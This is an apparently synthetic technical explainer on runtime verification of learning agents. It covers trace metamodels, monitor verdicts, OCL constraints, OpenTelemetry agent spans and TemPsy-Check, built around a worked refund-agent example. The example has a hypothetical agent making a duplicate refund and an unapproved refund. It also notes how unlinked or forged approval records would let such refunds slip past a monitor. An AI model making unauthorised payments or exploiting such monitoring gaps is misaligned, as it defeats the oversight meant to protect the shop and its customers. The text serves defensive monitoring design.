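# Runtime verification of learning agents with trace metamodels

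## Traces, properties and metamodels

Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define runtime verification as the study of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. A run is an execution the system actually produces, and the property is stated formally. According to *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, the field's research community grew out of a workshop established in 2001. It usually studies conventional software and hardware, and learning agents are a newer subject. A learning agent is a program that chooses its actions by a policy, a rule acquired through training. In some agents the policy keeps changing during use.

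One way to check a learning agent is to define in advance what a record of its behaviour may contain, store every run in that form, and test properties on the stored run. This definition is called a metamodel. No established method is called "runtime verification with trace metamodels". Metamodels come from model-driven engineering, in which software engineers work on structured descriptions of a system as much as on its code. The checking of learning agents comes from separate work on reinforcement learners and on agents built around language models.

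### Two kinds of learning agent

A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho (2023), in *Runtime Verification of Learning Properties for Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, describe a fictional police department that sends a patrol car each hour of the night to the docks, the slums or the bus station. A state combines an hour with a location, so six hourly shifts and three locations give eighteen states. The reward runs from 0 for a shift without crime to 3 for one in which the patrol spots something very severe. The program has to learn where crime occurs by sending cars.

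The other kind of agent is built around a language model, a neural network that produces text. Software around the network lets it call tools, which are functions such as a web search, a file reader or a payment service. In the loop that Elkoussy and Perez (2026) describe in *AgentLTL*, the model writes out a thought and proposes a call, giving the tool's name and arguments. The environment executes the call and returns a result, which the software appends to the text that the model reads before its next step. The reasoning between calls may be long, but it has external effects only through the calls (*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, 2026), so they are the natural place to monitor the agent.

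The source code of either agent reveals little about what the agent will do, because it defines how the learning or the loop works, while the behaviour depends on numerical parameters set during training. Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho note that the effect of any single parameter on a neural network's performance is neither apparent nor easy to assess. Even the patrol scheduler's designers do not know how long a patrol will take or which crimes it will prevent, and both affect what the scheduler learns. If an agent keeps learning in operation, new data can change its policy, so a property that held at design time may stop holding.

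When an agent uses a language model, its final answer may be no more informative than its code. Elkoussy and Perez show two runs of an agent that answers questions about a code repository. Both start from identical prompts and end in the same correct answer. In one, the agent searched, opened a file and looked up the relevant lines, but in the other it retrieved nothing and answered from its parameters. Where an institution requires the lookup, as in their example of a medical triage agent that must check for contraindications, telling the acceptable run from the unacceptable one requires a record of the steps.

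### Events, traces and monitors

An event is one recorded occurrence in a run, such as a tool call, an approval or a policy update. A state is a snapshot of the system or its surroundings at one moment. A trace is the ordered record of one run, made of events, states or both. Bartocci and colleagues stress that somebody has to choose which events to include, and that this choice determines which properties can be checked later. In their traffic light example, a rule requires green to come directly before red. The trace "green, pedestrian button, red" breaks this rule even though the light worked correctly, because the rule's author did not expect the trace to include button presses. Leaving out relevant events is worse, because if nobody records approvals, no property about approvals can be checked.

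A property is a formal statement that a trace satisfies or violates. Mathematically, it can be treated as the set of traces that satisfy it. People usually write properties in a temporal logic, which expresses statements about order and time with operators such as "always", "eventually", "until" and, for the past, "previously". A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports a verdict on a property. It can work online, while the agent runs, or offline, on a finished record. An offline monitor does not slow the agent down and can move back and forth through the whole run, but it detects a violation only after the damage is done. An online monitor can raise an alarm in time, but it must work quickly and on an incomplete trace. In both cases, users have to trust the monitor itself, which is one reason tools usually generate it automatically from the written property.

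Instrumentation extracts events from the running system. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a working-group report on the field, compares the main techniques. Existing logs require no extra instrumentation, but their contents are ad hoc and may lack the data needed to check a property. Code inserted into the program can reach almost any data, but may disturb the behaviour being observed. Wrapping a library so that every call to it passes through the monitor requires few changes and performs well, but exposes only what crosses that boundary. This limitation matters less for an agent that acts through tool calls, because its effects occur at the boundary. Monitoring a reinforcement learner is more demanding. One of the monitors that Mannucci and de Oliveira Filho design has to query the policy itself, a function inside the learner that does not appear in the stream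 of events.

The terminology for traces varies between fields. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, collects synonyms for "trace". A trace in runtime verification is called an "event sequence" or a "trajectory" in machine learning and an "event log" in process mining, which reconstructs working procedures from the records of business systems. The "eligibility traces" used in reinforcement learning are different. They are running records of recently visited states, which the learning algorithm uses to decide how much credit to give each state for a later reward. A trajectory normally includes states and rewards, but a conventional monitor needs only the events, and their order matters more than their timestamps.

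Researchers in runtime verification also disagree about what a trace is. In *What is a Trace?*, Reger and Havelund (2016) classified the field's traces along several dimensions. A trace may be a complete run or the beginning of one, and its time may be only an ordering or a measured quantity. Each point in the trace may hold one event or several, and an event may be just a name or also carry data. They attributed part of the disagreement to a division between researchers who start from a clean specification language and add instrumentation afterwards, and those who start from existing log files and whose specification language grows out of their code. They proposed a standard interface between instrumentation and monitor that would define the trace. This would let different tools share recordings, but it would rule out some optimisations, such as weaving the monitor into the program. A trace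 metamodel can serve as such an interface.

### Satisfied, violated, undecided

Take an agent that handles purchases, and the property "never pay without approval", meaning that an approval of the same purchase precedes every payment. Suppose the trace so far is: request 17, approve 17, pay 17, request 18. Nothing has gone wrong. Yet it would be misleading to report the property as satisfied, since the next event may be "pay 18". Leucker and Schallhart argue for this reason that a monitor needs three verdicts. Write *u* for the finite trace observed so far:

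- satisfied, if every possible continuation of *u* satisfies the property;
- violated, if no possible continuation of *u* satisfies it;
- undecided, in all other cases.

A monitor must therefore withhold a final verdict while some continuation of the trace could still overturn it, and give one as soon as all continuations agree. In the example, the verdict is "undecided" for four events. If "pay 18" comes next, the verdict changes to "violated" and stays there, because a later approval does not undo a payment made without one.

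*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) treats "undecided" as the absence of a truth value, not as a third value between true and false. Before the first observation, the statement "eventually the account is empty, or eventually the account is not empty" is already satisfied, since any run must contain a moment of one sort or the other, yet each half is undecided. If the second half is replaced with "eventually the order arrives", both halves are again undecided, but now so is the whole. A monitor therefore cannot work out the verdict on a compound property from the verdicts on its parts, and has to keep track of which continuations remain possible.

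"Never pay without approval" is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard account, in which a safety property forbids some "bad thing". If the bad thing happens, it happens at an identifiable point, and nothing afterwards can repair the run. A finite trace that reaches this point refutes the property, but no finite trace proves it as long as the agent may make more payments.

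No finite trace can refute the property "every request is eventually answered". If a trace contains request 19 and then ten thousand events without an answer, the next event might still be the answer. This is a liveness property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, meaning that every finite trace has some continuation that satisfies it. No finite trace can confirm it either, because after the agent answers request 19, request 20 may arrive and never be answered. *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Bauer, 2010) uses the same example for a property that no monitor can usefully check, since no finite observation settles it either way. By contrast, the first answer confirms the property "at least one request is eventually answered", although no finite trace can refute it.

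Few real requirements are as open-ended as that. Adding a deadline, as in "every request is answered within one minute", turns the liveness property into a safety property, provided the trace records the time. The other solution relies on the fact that many agent runs end. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, treat an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluate it with a version of temporal logic for finite traces, in which a request still open at the end counts as unanswered. Elkoussy and Perez do much the same in practice. Before each call, their tool checks the rules that a partial trace can break, and it checks the "eventually" rules once the run is over. The trace must then record that the run has ended, because otherwise a crash in the recorder would look the same as an agent ignoring its last request.

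Many properties mix safety and liveness, and Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. "The agent pays in the end, and only after approval" combines a safety requirement that approval come before payment with a liveness requirement that the agent eventually pay. An online monitor can enforce the first while the second is still pending. No general shortcut exists for telling from a formula's wording whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict on it. Bauer showed that for linear temporal logic, the most common of these logics, this question is as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

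### Metamodels and their instances

A metamodel defines the kinds of element a model can contain, their attributes and the relations allowed between them. For example, a metamodel for a lending library's records could specify that a member has a name, a book has a title, and a loan has a first day, a due day, and references to exactly one member and exactly one book. The entry "Ana has *Middlemarch* from day 120 to day 141" belongs to a model, or instance, that conforms to this metamodel. *Supporting Design Decisions in Rule-Based Model Transformations* (2026) formally defines a metamodel as a finite set of metaclasses (the kinds) with a set of properties for each, and a model as a finite set of elements with one function that assigns each element its metaclass and another that gives each of the element's properties a value. Here, a "property" is an attribute or a reference, not a temporal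 statement like those above, and a "model" is not a language model.

Some requirements cannot be expressed as kinds and relations. The library's metamodel can require a loan to have two days, but it needs a separate condition to require that the due day come after the first day. Such conditions can be written in the Object Constraint Language (OCL), which was designed for them. The library's rule is `context Loan inv: self.dueDay > self.firstDay`, where `inv` marks an invariant, a condition that every instance must meet. According to *B-OCL* (2025), IBM introduced OCL in 1995 and the Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, adopted it in 1997. The current version on OMG's *Object Constraint Language* (2014) page is 2.4. OCL expressions can query or constrain a model but cannot change it, so checking a record never alters it.

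A trace metamodel applies the same idea to a run. Its kinds might be "request", "approval" and "payment", and a trace instance is one recorded run stored as objects of these kinds. Reger and Havelund give a small real example from a tool called OCLR-Check, whose trace file lists numbered elements, each with a timestamp and a reference to an event. OCL has no operators for "earlier" or "eventually", but the numbers record each event's position in the run, so "there is an earlier approval" can be written as an ordinary condition on stored objects.

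Ahrendt and colleagues observe that logs are typically unstructured or half-structured and need processing before a monitor can use them. Even a tidy log can be ambiguous. For example, the entry `approve (Eve,500)`, in one of the formats that Reger and Havelund reproduce, does not show whether 500 is a sum of money or a document number. In a trace instance, the field has a name and a type, and the approval can point to the request it approves, so a monitor does not have to match the two by comparing numbers or times. A program can also check each record against the metamodel on arrival and reject one with a missing field or a reference to something that does not exist. The drawbacks are the work of designing the metamodel and the size of the traces, at least in XML, which Reger and Havelund call very verbose even when compacted.

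A metamodel can be too strict. If it requires every payment to refer to an approval, a payment without one becomes a malformed record, and the software may discard the event the monitor was meant to catch. The metamodel must therefore be able to represent misconduct, which the property then forbids. A well-formed record can also be false, since an approval that the instrumentation invented or attached to the wrong request still passes the structural test.

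A monitor's verdict covers only the run it has read. Even if the purchasing agent has obtained approval for a thousand payments in a row, it may make the next one without approval. Model checking automatically searches all behaviours of a model for one that violates a property, and can in favourable cases prove that the agent never pays without approval in any run of the model. The model is a description of the states a system can be in and the steps between them. Somebody has to build it beforehand, it often has too many states to search, and the real system may behave differently. A monitor needs no such description and works on a system whose internals are hidden. For this reason, *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, recommends runtime verification as a complement to proof, not a replacement, where a language model makes it impractical to verify the whole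 system.

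## Deciding what the metamodel of a trace contains

Published definitions of what a trace contains come mainly from model-driven engineering and from debugging tools for language-model agents. In model-driven engineering, the running system is itself a model with exact rules. Developers who use the debugging tools mostly want to know what went wrong and how long it took. Someone who wants to monitor a learning agent can borrow from both kinds of definition, but neither fits without changes.

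### Events, states or both

Ancona and colleagues, who work on systems of several interacting agents, give a very general definition. In NOVAE, their proposed architecture for agents that verify, learn and explain, a trace is a triple:

⟨run event, [(state₀, changer₀), (state₁, changer₁), …, (stateₙ, changerₙ)], final state⟩

The run event starts the system, for example when somebody switches a device on. A changer is an event that alters the system's own state, such as an action or a newly adopted goal. The trace does not record the changer's effects on the surroundings. Each state must be a possible result of the changer before it. One changer may have several possible results, so the definition also covers systems that behave unpredictably. Each state is paired with the changer that follows it, except the final state, which has no changer after it. Either the state or the changer may be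 missing from a pair, and a timestamp counts as part of the state.

Ancona and colleagues let a monitor read only the changers, because it checks observed events rather than the system's internal state. In their example, a cleaning robot's log for a single reasoning cycle contains twenty lines of beliefs, plans and perceptions, but the monitor needs only `+pos(r1,1,0)`, which records the robot's perception of its new position. A filter extracts such items from the full log, and the user can set it to keep perceptions, messages, actions or adopted goals, depending on the property. The logger stays the same, because other programs need the items the filter removes. For example, a program that explains why an agent went to a restaurant needs states, such as the agent being hungry or the fridge being empty. In their design for reinforcement learning, the learner receives only states, because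 it produces the changers itself.

A trace that contains only events suits properties about order, such as "never pay without approval". It suits "the battery never falls below 20%" less well, because somebody has to turn every relevant battery reading into an event. Bousse, Mayerhofer and colleagues (2017) also point out in *Advanced and efficient execution trace management for executable domain-specific modeling languages* that anyone who later wants the states has to reconstruct them by replaying the events. Replay requires rules for how each step changes the state, which an executable model has but a customer's mailbox or a payment service lacks.

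Full states are no easier to obtain. When Ancona and colleagues apply their definition to a language model that reasons step by step, the state consists of the network's neurons and parameters, which they describe as not inspectable. Elkoussy and Perez store no explicit state. Their trace is a finite sequence of tool calls, each recorded with the tool's name, arguments, result and position in the sequence. The results capture some state, since looking up an order returns its status at that moment. But the format records no times, so a monitor can check that an order was looked up before it was refunded, but not that it was refunded within ten minutes of the approval.

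For most agents, a workable compromise is to store events and attach to each one only the state that the properties mention, such as the time. The designer must also decide whether an action that never took place counts as an event. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), the trace contains every tool call that the language model requests, including those that the surrounding software blocks. Each entry records whether the software admitted or denied the call, or whether a human approved or denied it. Without the blocked calls, a monitor cannot check whether an agent stops trying after a refusal.

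### One metamodel for all systems, or one for each

A generic metamodel can be very small. The one used by the checker TemPsy-Check, for example, has two classes. Almost any run fits into such a format, and developers can write viewers and checkers for it once. However, a concept such as "refund" is not part of the metamodel and appears only as a value in some text field, so every property has to define how to find and interpret it.

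A specific metamodel has a class for refunds, but somebody has to design it and its tools. Bousse and colleagues automate this work for executable domain-specific modelling languages. These are small languages for describing how one kind of system behaves, with rules for running the descriptions. Their running example is the Petri net, a diagram made up of transitions and places that hold tokens. When a transition fires, it takes one token from each input place and adds one to each output place.

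Their generator produces a trace metamodel from the definition of the language. It creates a class for the values of each attribute that can change during a run, a class for each kind of object with such attributes, which lists those values in chronological order, and a class for applications of each observable rule. For a Petri net language, it creates eleven classes, including `TokensValue`, `TracedPlace` and `FireStep`. If two transitions fire in a run, and one place goes from one token to none and stays empty, the run has three states but the trace stores only two values for that place. An analysis that needs the largest number of tokens the place ever held reads only those two values.

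Bousse and colleagues tested the method on fUML, an executable part of the modelling language UML. The task was to find differences in behaviour between two models by comparing their traces. The baseline was a generic metamodel that copies the whole model after every state change. They also tried a reduced version of their own metamodel, which records only what this task needs.

| | Generic, with copies | Generated for fUML | Generated, then reduced |
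|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the comparison (generated = 1) | 62 on average, range 40–87 | 1 | about the same |
| Memory for the trace (generated = 1) | 4.3 | 1 | about 0.04 |
| Lines of code for the comparison rules | 109 | 45 | 45 |
| Slowdown of the run from recording | 7.81% | 7.25% | 0.86% |

The generic metamodel is a weak baseline, because copying an entire model to record one change is wasteful. A generic format that stored only changes might remove much of the difference in memory use. Bousse and colleagues attribute the gain in speed mainly to direct access to each element's history, which a generic format could also partly offer. The shorter rules matter more for anyone writing properties. The generated version needed none of the generic version's four type checks, because its classes already specify each object's type.

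The reduction also explains why the slowdown nearly vanished. A program reads the code of the analysis, lists every class and attribute the analysis uses, and has the generator leave out the other data. For fUML this cut the classes for values, objects and steps from 771 to 51. A team monitoring an agent can likewise write the properties first and record only the data they mention. But if somebody thinks of a new property after an incident, the old traces may lack the data to check it. Ancona and colleagues avoid this by logging everything and filtering later, which takes more storage and keeps more sensitive material. Leaning towards the fuller record seems sensible in the first months of an agent's use, when nobody yet knows which properties will matter.

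None of these experiments involved a learning agent, and the generator could not process one directly. It needs rules that define how states change, and a trained policy has no such rules in readable form. The tool definitions of a language-model agent are a more promising input. They typically list each tool's parameters with their types and permitted values. A weather tool, for instance, might take a place as text and a unit that must be either Celsius or Fahrenheit. A program could generate one class per tool from these definitions, but a human designer would have to model approvals and policy updates.

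### Storing states as instances of a system model

When the properties concern states, the trace can be a sequence of snapshots. Macías, Scheffel and colleagues, in *Integration of Runtime Verification into Metamodeling*, use this design for small LEGO robots. They arrange their models in levels, and each level supplies the types for the one below. The top level is a modelling language with the kinds of element that a robot can have. The next level is the model of the actual system, and the level below that consists of the snapshots, each of which contains the elements that are active at one moment. As the robot's model runs, transformation rules produce each new snapshot from the previous one.

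The properties are formulas of linear temporal logic, which normally contain atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false at each moment. Macías and colleagues use a fragment of a model as the proposition, which is true in a snapshot if the fragment matches in at least one place and false otherwise. For example, if a robot has to stop at obstacles, one fragment could be a pressed touch sensor and another a running motor. The property would be that whenever the sensor fragment matches, the motor fragment does not match in the next snapshot. Because the fragments consist of elements from the system's own model, the properties and the model stay consistent as development goes on.

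The rule "at least one match" discards information needed to check many properties of agents. For example, a shop's refund agent might be checked with one fragment for "an approved order" and another for "a refunded order". If a human approves order 17 and the agent refunds order 18, both fragments match and the refund appears approved. Within a single snapshot, a fragment can prevent this error by requiring both marks on the same order. Fragments can't enforce that across snapshots unless someone writes a separate one for every order number. Macías and colleagues mention variables as a possible extension. Their short paper describes a design and a small case study, and gives no measurements of speed or storage.

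The timing of snapshots also matters. Bousse and colleagues explain why with a Petri net. Halfway through a firing, the tokens have left the input places but have not reached the output places, so the net is not in a valid state under its own rules. A refund agent passes through a similar moment if the money has left the account but the order does not yet count as refunded. A snapshot taken then could make a correct refund look like a violation, so the recorder should wait until the step is complete.

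### Trees of timed spans

According to *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), tools that record language-model agents mostly build on OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for collecting data about running software. OpenTelemetry's basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with an identifier, a name, start and end times, and further attributes. Spans form a tree in which each operation is a child of the one that called it. Kohl and colleagues record one trace per turn, meaning one input from the user and one response from the agent, with separate spans for memory access, language-model calls and tool use. Their test programs then compare the spans with the expected behaviour, often replacing the language model's answers with prepared ones to make the test repeatable. This is close to offline monitoring, except that the traces come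 from test runs.

A tree of spans records how long each operation took, which operation caused which, and where an error occurred. Spans can overlap, so a temporal property such as "approved before refunded" needs more exact wording, for example that the approval ended before the refund began. If every turn is its own trace, two refunds of the same order in different turns end up in different traces. Kohl and colleagues link the turns of a conversation through the attribute `ai.conversation.id`. OpenTelemetry calls it `gen_ai.conversation.id`, so a monitor that checks for only one name would miss the other. Neither attribute links refunds from separate conversations.

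OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI come closest to a common metamodel for such agents. In the version published on the project's main site, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* require only the operation name on every tool call, plus an error type if the call fails. The tool name is recommended. The arguments and the result are optional, switched off unless the user asks for them, and have the type "any", which permits every kind of value. A record can therefore conform fully without showing that the agent refunded anything, let alone which order. Leaving this content out by default is reasonable, since messages and arguments may contain personal data and take up a lot of space. A developer can keep the full content in separate storage, with its own access rights, and put a reference to it on the span. For a monitor of refunds, an order number in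 its own field would often be enough.

The conventions also lack events for approvals and policy updates. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* list eight operations, including chat, retrieval, tool calls and agent invocation, though developers may add names of their own. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader*, an article in a company magazine, objects from an auditor's viewpoint that no attribute records a human's decision and nothing ties an approval to the action it authorised. Some products do record approvals. Cloudflare's *Tracing* documentation describes traces in which they appear as spans below the agent's turn. The same documentation shows that a trace's contents also depend on settings. Of two agent frameworks that produce Cloudflare's standard span structure, one leaves out messages and tool data by default and the other stores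 them.

These details may change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the conventions moved to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" there, with no official release. A program called Weaver can check recorded data against the conventions, much as a modelling tool checks an instance against its metamodel. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents write the instrumentation for new frameworks, Weaver checks the data it emits, and engineers review the result.

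*AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) adds more structure. Its Python package sorts records into three "surfaces": operational for the agent's method calls, cognitive for the language model's prompts and reasoning, and contextual for contact with databases, files and web services. Records on all three surfaces share an envelope that contains a unique identifier, the surface, the trace and span identifiers, and the time. The package checks each record against this schema when writing it.

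Much of the envelope's content is still loosely structured. The operational records summarise arguments and results, for example by giving the number of arguments, so an order number may be lost. When the package exports a record to OpenTelemetry, it turns structured values into strings where necessary, and a monitor that receives them has to parse them. Logging errors never stop the agent, which is reasonable in a debugging tool, but a monitor could mistake an approval that was given but not logged for one that was never given. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) credits AgentTrace with progress towards structured records and calls for more, including typed relations between records, such as "depends on", "triggers" and "invalidates", and fields for human approvals and changes of state. The tree of spans only relates a caller to what it calls, and an approval does not normally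 call the refund it permits.

### A metamodel for a refund agent

Suppose a shop uses a language-model agent to handle refunds. When a customer asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, a human approves the refund, and the agent pays it. The shop sometimes retrains the agent, and the new policy can take over in the middle of a run. The following metamodel covers what the shop wants to check.

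| Class | Attributes and references |
|---|---|
| `Trace` | `events`: ordered list of events; `ended`: true once the run is over |
| `Event` | `time`: seconds since the run began; `policyVersion`: number of the policy in force |
| `Message` | `kind`: request or reply; `orderNo`: whole number |
| `ToolCall` | `tool`: lookup or refund; `orderNo`: whole number |
| `Approval` | `orderNo`: whole number; `request`: reference to exactly one message |
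| `PolicyUpdate` | `newVersion`: whole number |

`Event` holds only what its four subclasses have in common, so every message, tool call, approval and policy update has a time and a policy version. The version is a small piece of state attached to each event, similar to NOVAE's pairs. A monitor could instead work it out from the last policy update, but only if that update took place after the recording began. For a tool call, `time` is when the agent issues the call.

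The metamodel is specific to the shop, but less so than one from Bousse and colleagues' generator would be. With a class for each tool, `Refund` could have an amount without `Lookup` needing one. The single class `ToolCall` is easier to extend, since the designer only adds a permitted value when the agent gets a new tool. However, `ToolCall` currently has no amount, so nobody can check whether a refund exceeded the price of the goods.

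Here is a trace instance with seven events, from a run that has ended:

| Event | `time` | Class | Other values | `policyVersion` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 0 | `Message` | request, order 17 | 3 |
| e2 | 4 | `ToolCall` | lookup, order 17 | 3 |
| e3 | 9 | `Approval` | order 17, for request e1 | 3 |
| e4 | 12 | `ToolCall` | refund, order 17 | 3 |
| e5 | 650 | `PolicyUpdate` | new version 4 | 3 |
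| e6 | 700 | `ToolCall` | refund, order 17 | 4 |
| e7 | 705 | `ToolCall` | refund, order 18 | 4 |

The update has policy version 3 because that version is in force until the update takes effect. Classes and types alone would still permit some nonsense, for instance an event with an earlier time than its predecessor. Two conditions in OCL exclude the worst of it:

```
context Trace inv timeOrder:
  self.events->forAll(a, b |
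    self.events->indexOf(a) < self.events->indexOf(b)
      implies a.time <= b.time)

context Approval inv sameOrder:
  self.request.orderNo = self.orderNo
```

The condition `timeOrder` requires that times never decrease along the list. If two events occur in the same second, their position in the list determines which came first. The condition `sameOrder` requires that an approval concern the same order as the request it refers to.

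Suppose that at t=703 the recorder receives another record, an approval with order number 18 that refers to request e1. All its fields are present and have the right types, but e1 is about order 17, so the `sameOrder` check fails and the recorder rejects the record. If it had accepted the record, the refund of order 18 two seconds later would have looked approved. The recorder should store the rejected record separately and alert somebody, because the cause may be a fault in the instrumentation or an attempt to pass off one approval as another.

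Events e6 and e7 look like misconduct, since the agent refunds order 17 a second time and refunds order 18 without a request or an approval. But both events are well-formed, so they stay in the trace to be checked against the properties.

### Omissions that hide violations

Designers of agent traces often leave out the policy version. Without it, the trace above still contains three refunds, but nobody can tell that the unobjectionable one came from version 3 and the two doubtful ones from version 4. Three refunds are too few to judge either version, but over thousands of runs the shop would want to compare how often each version breaks a rule. It can't do this without recorded versions, nor can it check properties such as "no refund relies on an approval given under an earlier policy". Recording only the update as an event helps within a single run, but most updates probably happen between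 runs, where no trace contains them. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, the nearest equivalents are an agent version, which is an optional free-form string supplied by the application, and two names for the language model, one in the request and one in the response. The name in the response can be more exact. In the specification's examples, the request contains `gpt-4` and the response contains `gpt-4-0613`. A recorder that can store only one of these names should store the one in the response.

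An approval without a link to its object does more harm, because the monitor keeps running but gives the wrong answer. If e3 recorded only that somebody approved something at t=9, the monitor could check at most that some approval came before each refund. All three refunds would pass, including the refund of order 18. If e3 also records the order number, the monitor can catch e7. To catch e6, the shop must also decide how many refunds an approval covers, because the approval at t=9 does concern order 17 and does precede the second refund. If each approval covers only one refund, the monitor can compare the number of refunds with the number of approvals for each order. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* avoids the problem for calls that need a decision at the gate, because it makes the human's decision part of the call's record.

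Recording free text instead of a typed field makes values harder to compare later. If the order number appears in a sentence such as "please refund my headphones, order no. 17", and the refund tool writes it as "#0017", the monitor has to match the two. A language model can do the translation afterwards. *VEPA* (2026), a system that screens the behaviour of language-model agents, uses a model to convert a whole run into a single typed event. The schema lists the permitted values for every field, and the model must write "unknown" where evidence is missing and must not infer authorisation unless the run positively shows it. That instruction is worth copying, but the monitor's verdict now depends on a second learned system reading the text correctly. A single event per run also omits the order of steps, so the monitor cannot use it to check that the approval came before the refund. If the refund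 software already holds the order number as a number, recording it as one takes less work and is safer.

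## Writing properties and checking them on a trace instance

The refund trace contains one approval, for order 17 at t=9, and three refunds. Whether the agent broke the rule that "refunds need approval" depends on how the shop spells the rule out. Three readings give three different sets of verdicts:

| Property | t=12, order 17 | t=700, order 17 | t=705, order 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some approval came earlier | holds | holds | holds |
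| An approval for the same order came earlier | holds | holds | violated |
| An approval for the same order came at most 600 seconds earlier | holds | violated | violated |

At t=700 the approval is 691 seconds old, which is too old for the strictest reading. All the readings depend only on past events, so a monitor can judge each refund when it happens and never has to revise the verdict. None of them forbids a second refund as such, so another refund of order 17 at t=500 would have passed every test in the table.

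To check any of this automatically, the shop needs a formal language. It can use a small language made for temporal properties, OCL conditions on the trace instance, or a temporal logic with its own monitor.

### From a log to a verdict in TemPsy-Check

In *A Model-Driven Approach to Trace Checking of Pattern-based Temporal Properties*, Dou, Bianculli and Briand describe TemPsy-Check, a tool that checks temporal properties with an ordinary OCL checker. They built it with Luxembourg's national centre for information technology, which wanted to check its electronic government services. The centre already used model-driven engineering and accepted only tools that follow OMG's standards. This ruled out translating the properties into temporal logic and running a specialised monitor.

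The tool's metamodel has a class `Trace`, which contains a sequence of `TraceElement` objects. Each element has a string `event` and a whole number `timestamp`. TemPsy-Check reads a CSV log, translates it into an intermediate text format, and generates a trace instance from that. The refund at t=12 would become an element with the event `refund` and the timestamp 12. The element has no field for the order number, although Dou and colleagues note that users can extend the metamodel with richer events.

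Users write the properties in a language called TemPsy, short for "Temporal Properties made easy". A TemPsy property consists of a scope, which selects parts of the trace, and a pattern, which those parts must satisfy. Most of the scopes and patterns come from a catalogue that Dwyer and colleagues compiled in the late 1990s:

| Scope | Part of the trace it selects |
|---|---|
| `globally` | the whole trace |
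| `before X` | everything up to the first X |
| `after X` | everything following the first X |
| `between X and Y` | each stretch from an X to the next Y |
| `after X until Y` | the same, plus a final stretch in which no Y follows |

| Pattern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| `never A` (absence) | A does not occur |
| `eventually A` (existence) | A occurs, optionally at least, at most or exactly a given number of times |
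| `A preceding B` (precedence) | every B has an earlier A |
| `B responding A` (response) | every A has a later B |

Another pattern covers "every event is A". Scopes can refer to a particular occurrence, such as the second X, and both scopes and order patterns can include a time distance. The weakest reading of the shop's rule is written `globally approve preceding refund`.

TemPsy-Check converts each property into an object and attaches it to the `Trace` object. The OCL checker then evaluates a single invariant, which is the same for all properties. For each attached property, the invariant looks up the type of scope and calls a matching function, such as `applyScopeBefore`, which returns a list of sub-traces. It then looks up the type of pattern and applies another function, such as `checkPatternPrecedence`, to every sub-trace in the list. In the notation of the accompanying technical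 report, *A Model-Driven Approach to Offline Trace Checking of Temporal Properties with OCL* (Dou, Bianculli and Briand, 2014):

λ ⊨ ⟨s, p⟩  if and only if  ψ[p](λ′) is true for every λ′ in φ[s](λ)

Here λ is the trace, s the scope and p the pattern. φ[s](λ) is the set of sub-traces that the scope selects, and ψ[p] is the test for the pattern.

For `globally approve preceding refund`, the scope function returns the whole refund trace. The pattern function finds the approval at t=9 before it reaches the first refund at t=12, and returns true. It can ignore later refunds because any approval before the first refund also precedes the rest. This is no longer enough if the shop adds a maximum distance, as in `globally approve preceding at most 600 tu refund`, where `tu` stands for time units. Each refund then needs an approval within the previous 600 time units, and the property fails at t=700.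 An approval of order 99 at t=699 would make the property hold again, because the event names don't identify the order being approved.

The verdict is only true or false, so somebody still has to find the refund that caused a violation. *Model-Driven Trace Diagnostics for Pattern-based Temporal Specifications* (Dou, Bianculli and Briand, 2018) presents a later tool by the same researchers that collects diagnostic information about violations. The tool takes less than ten seconds for a trace of one million events.

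### Speed on traces of a million events

Dou and colleagues took their test properties from the 47 requirements of one government application, which manages identity cards for diplomatic personnel and involves no learning agent. The main evaluation covers the twelve properties with the scope `globally`, which are the most demanding because the checker has to consider the whole trace. For each property, they generated ten artificial traces with 100,000 to one million events each.

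Checking time grew linearly with trace length, from about a tenth of a second to just over two seconds for a million events. Precedence and response took longest. For large traces, loading accounted for a quarter to a third of the time, but the tool needs to load a trace only once to check several properties.

The researchers compared TemPsy-Check with MonPoly, a specialised monitor for temporal logic. On nine of the twelve properties, the tools' running times differed by less than a second. TemPsy-Check was much faster on the other three, where MonPoly took up to almost eight seconds. Two of those three properties limit how often an event occurs, and the third concerns chains of events. When the researchers checked ten properties together on traces of one to ten million events, the tools performed similarly up to six million events, and MonPoly was slower on longer traces.

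This is a good result for a general-purpose OCL checker, but it doesn't show that OCL is the faster technology. MonPoly supports a richer language, which may slow it down. The researchers also had to translate the properties by hand, and they point out that equivalent formulas written differently could have produced other times. The evaluation did not measure how many real faults a checker finds, and artificial traces are unsuitable for that. The checker should be just as fast on traces from learning agents, because it works the same way whatever program produced the events. The shop still can't use TemPsy to connect a refund to its order.

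### The same property in OCL and in temporal logic

With the refund agent's own metamodel, the shop can write the strictest reading directly in OCL:

```
context Trace inv recentApproval:
  self.events->selectByKind(ToolCall)
    ->select(r | r.tool = Tool::refund)
    ->forAll(r |
      self.events->selectByKind(Approval)->exists(a |
        a.orderNo = r.orderNo
        and self.events->indexOf(a) < self.events->indexOf(r)
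        and r.time - a.time <= 600))
```

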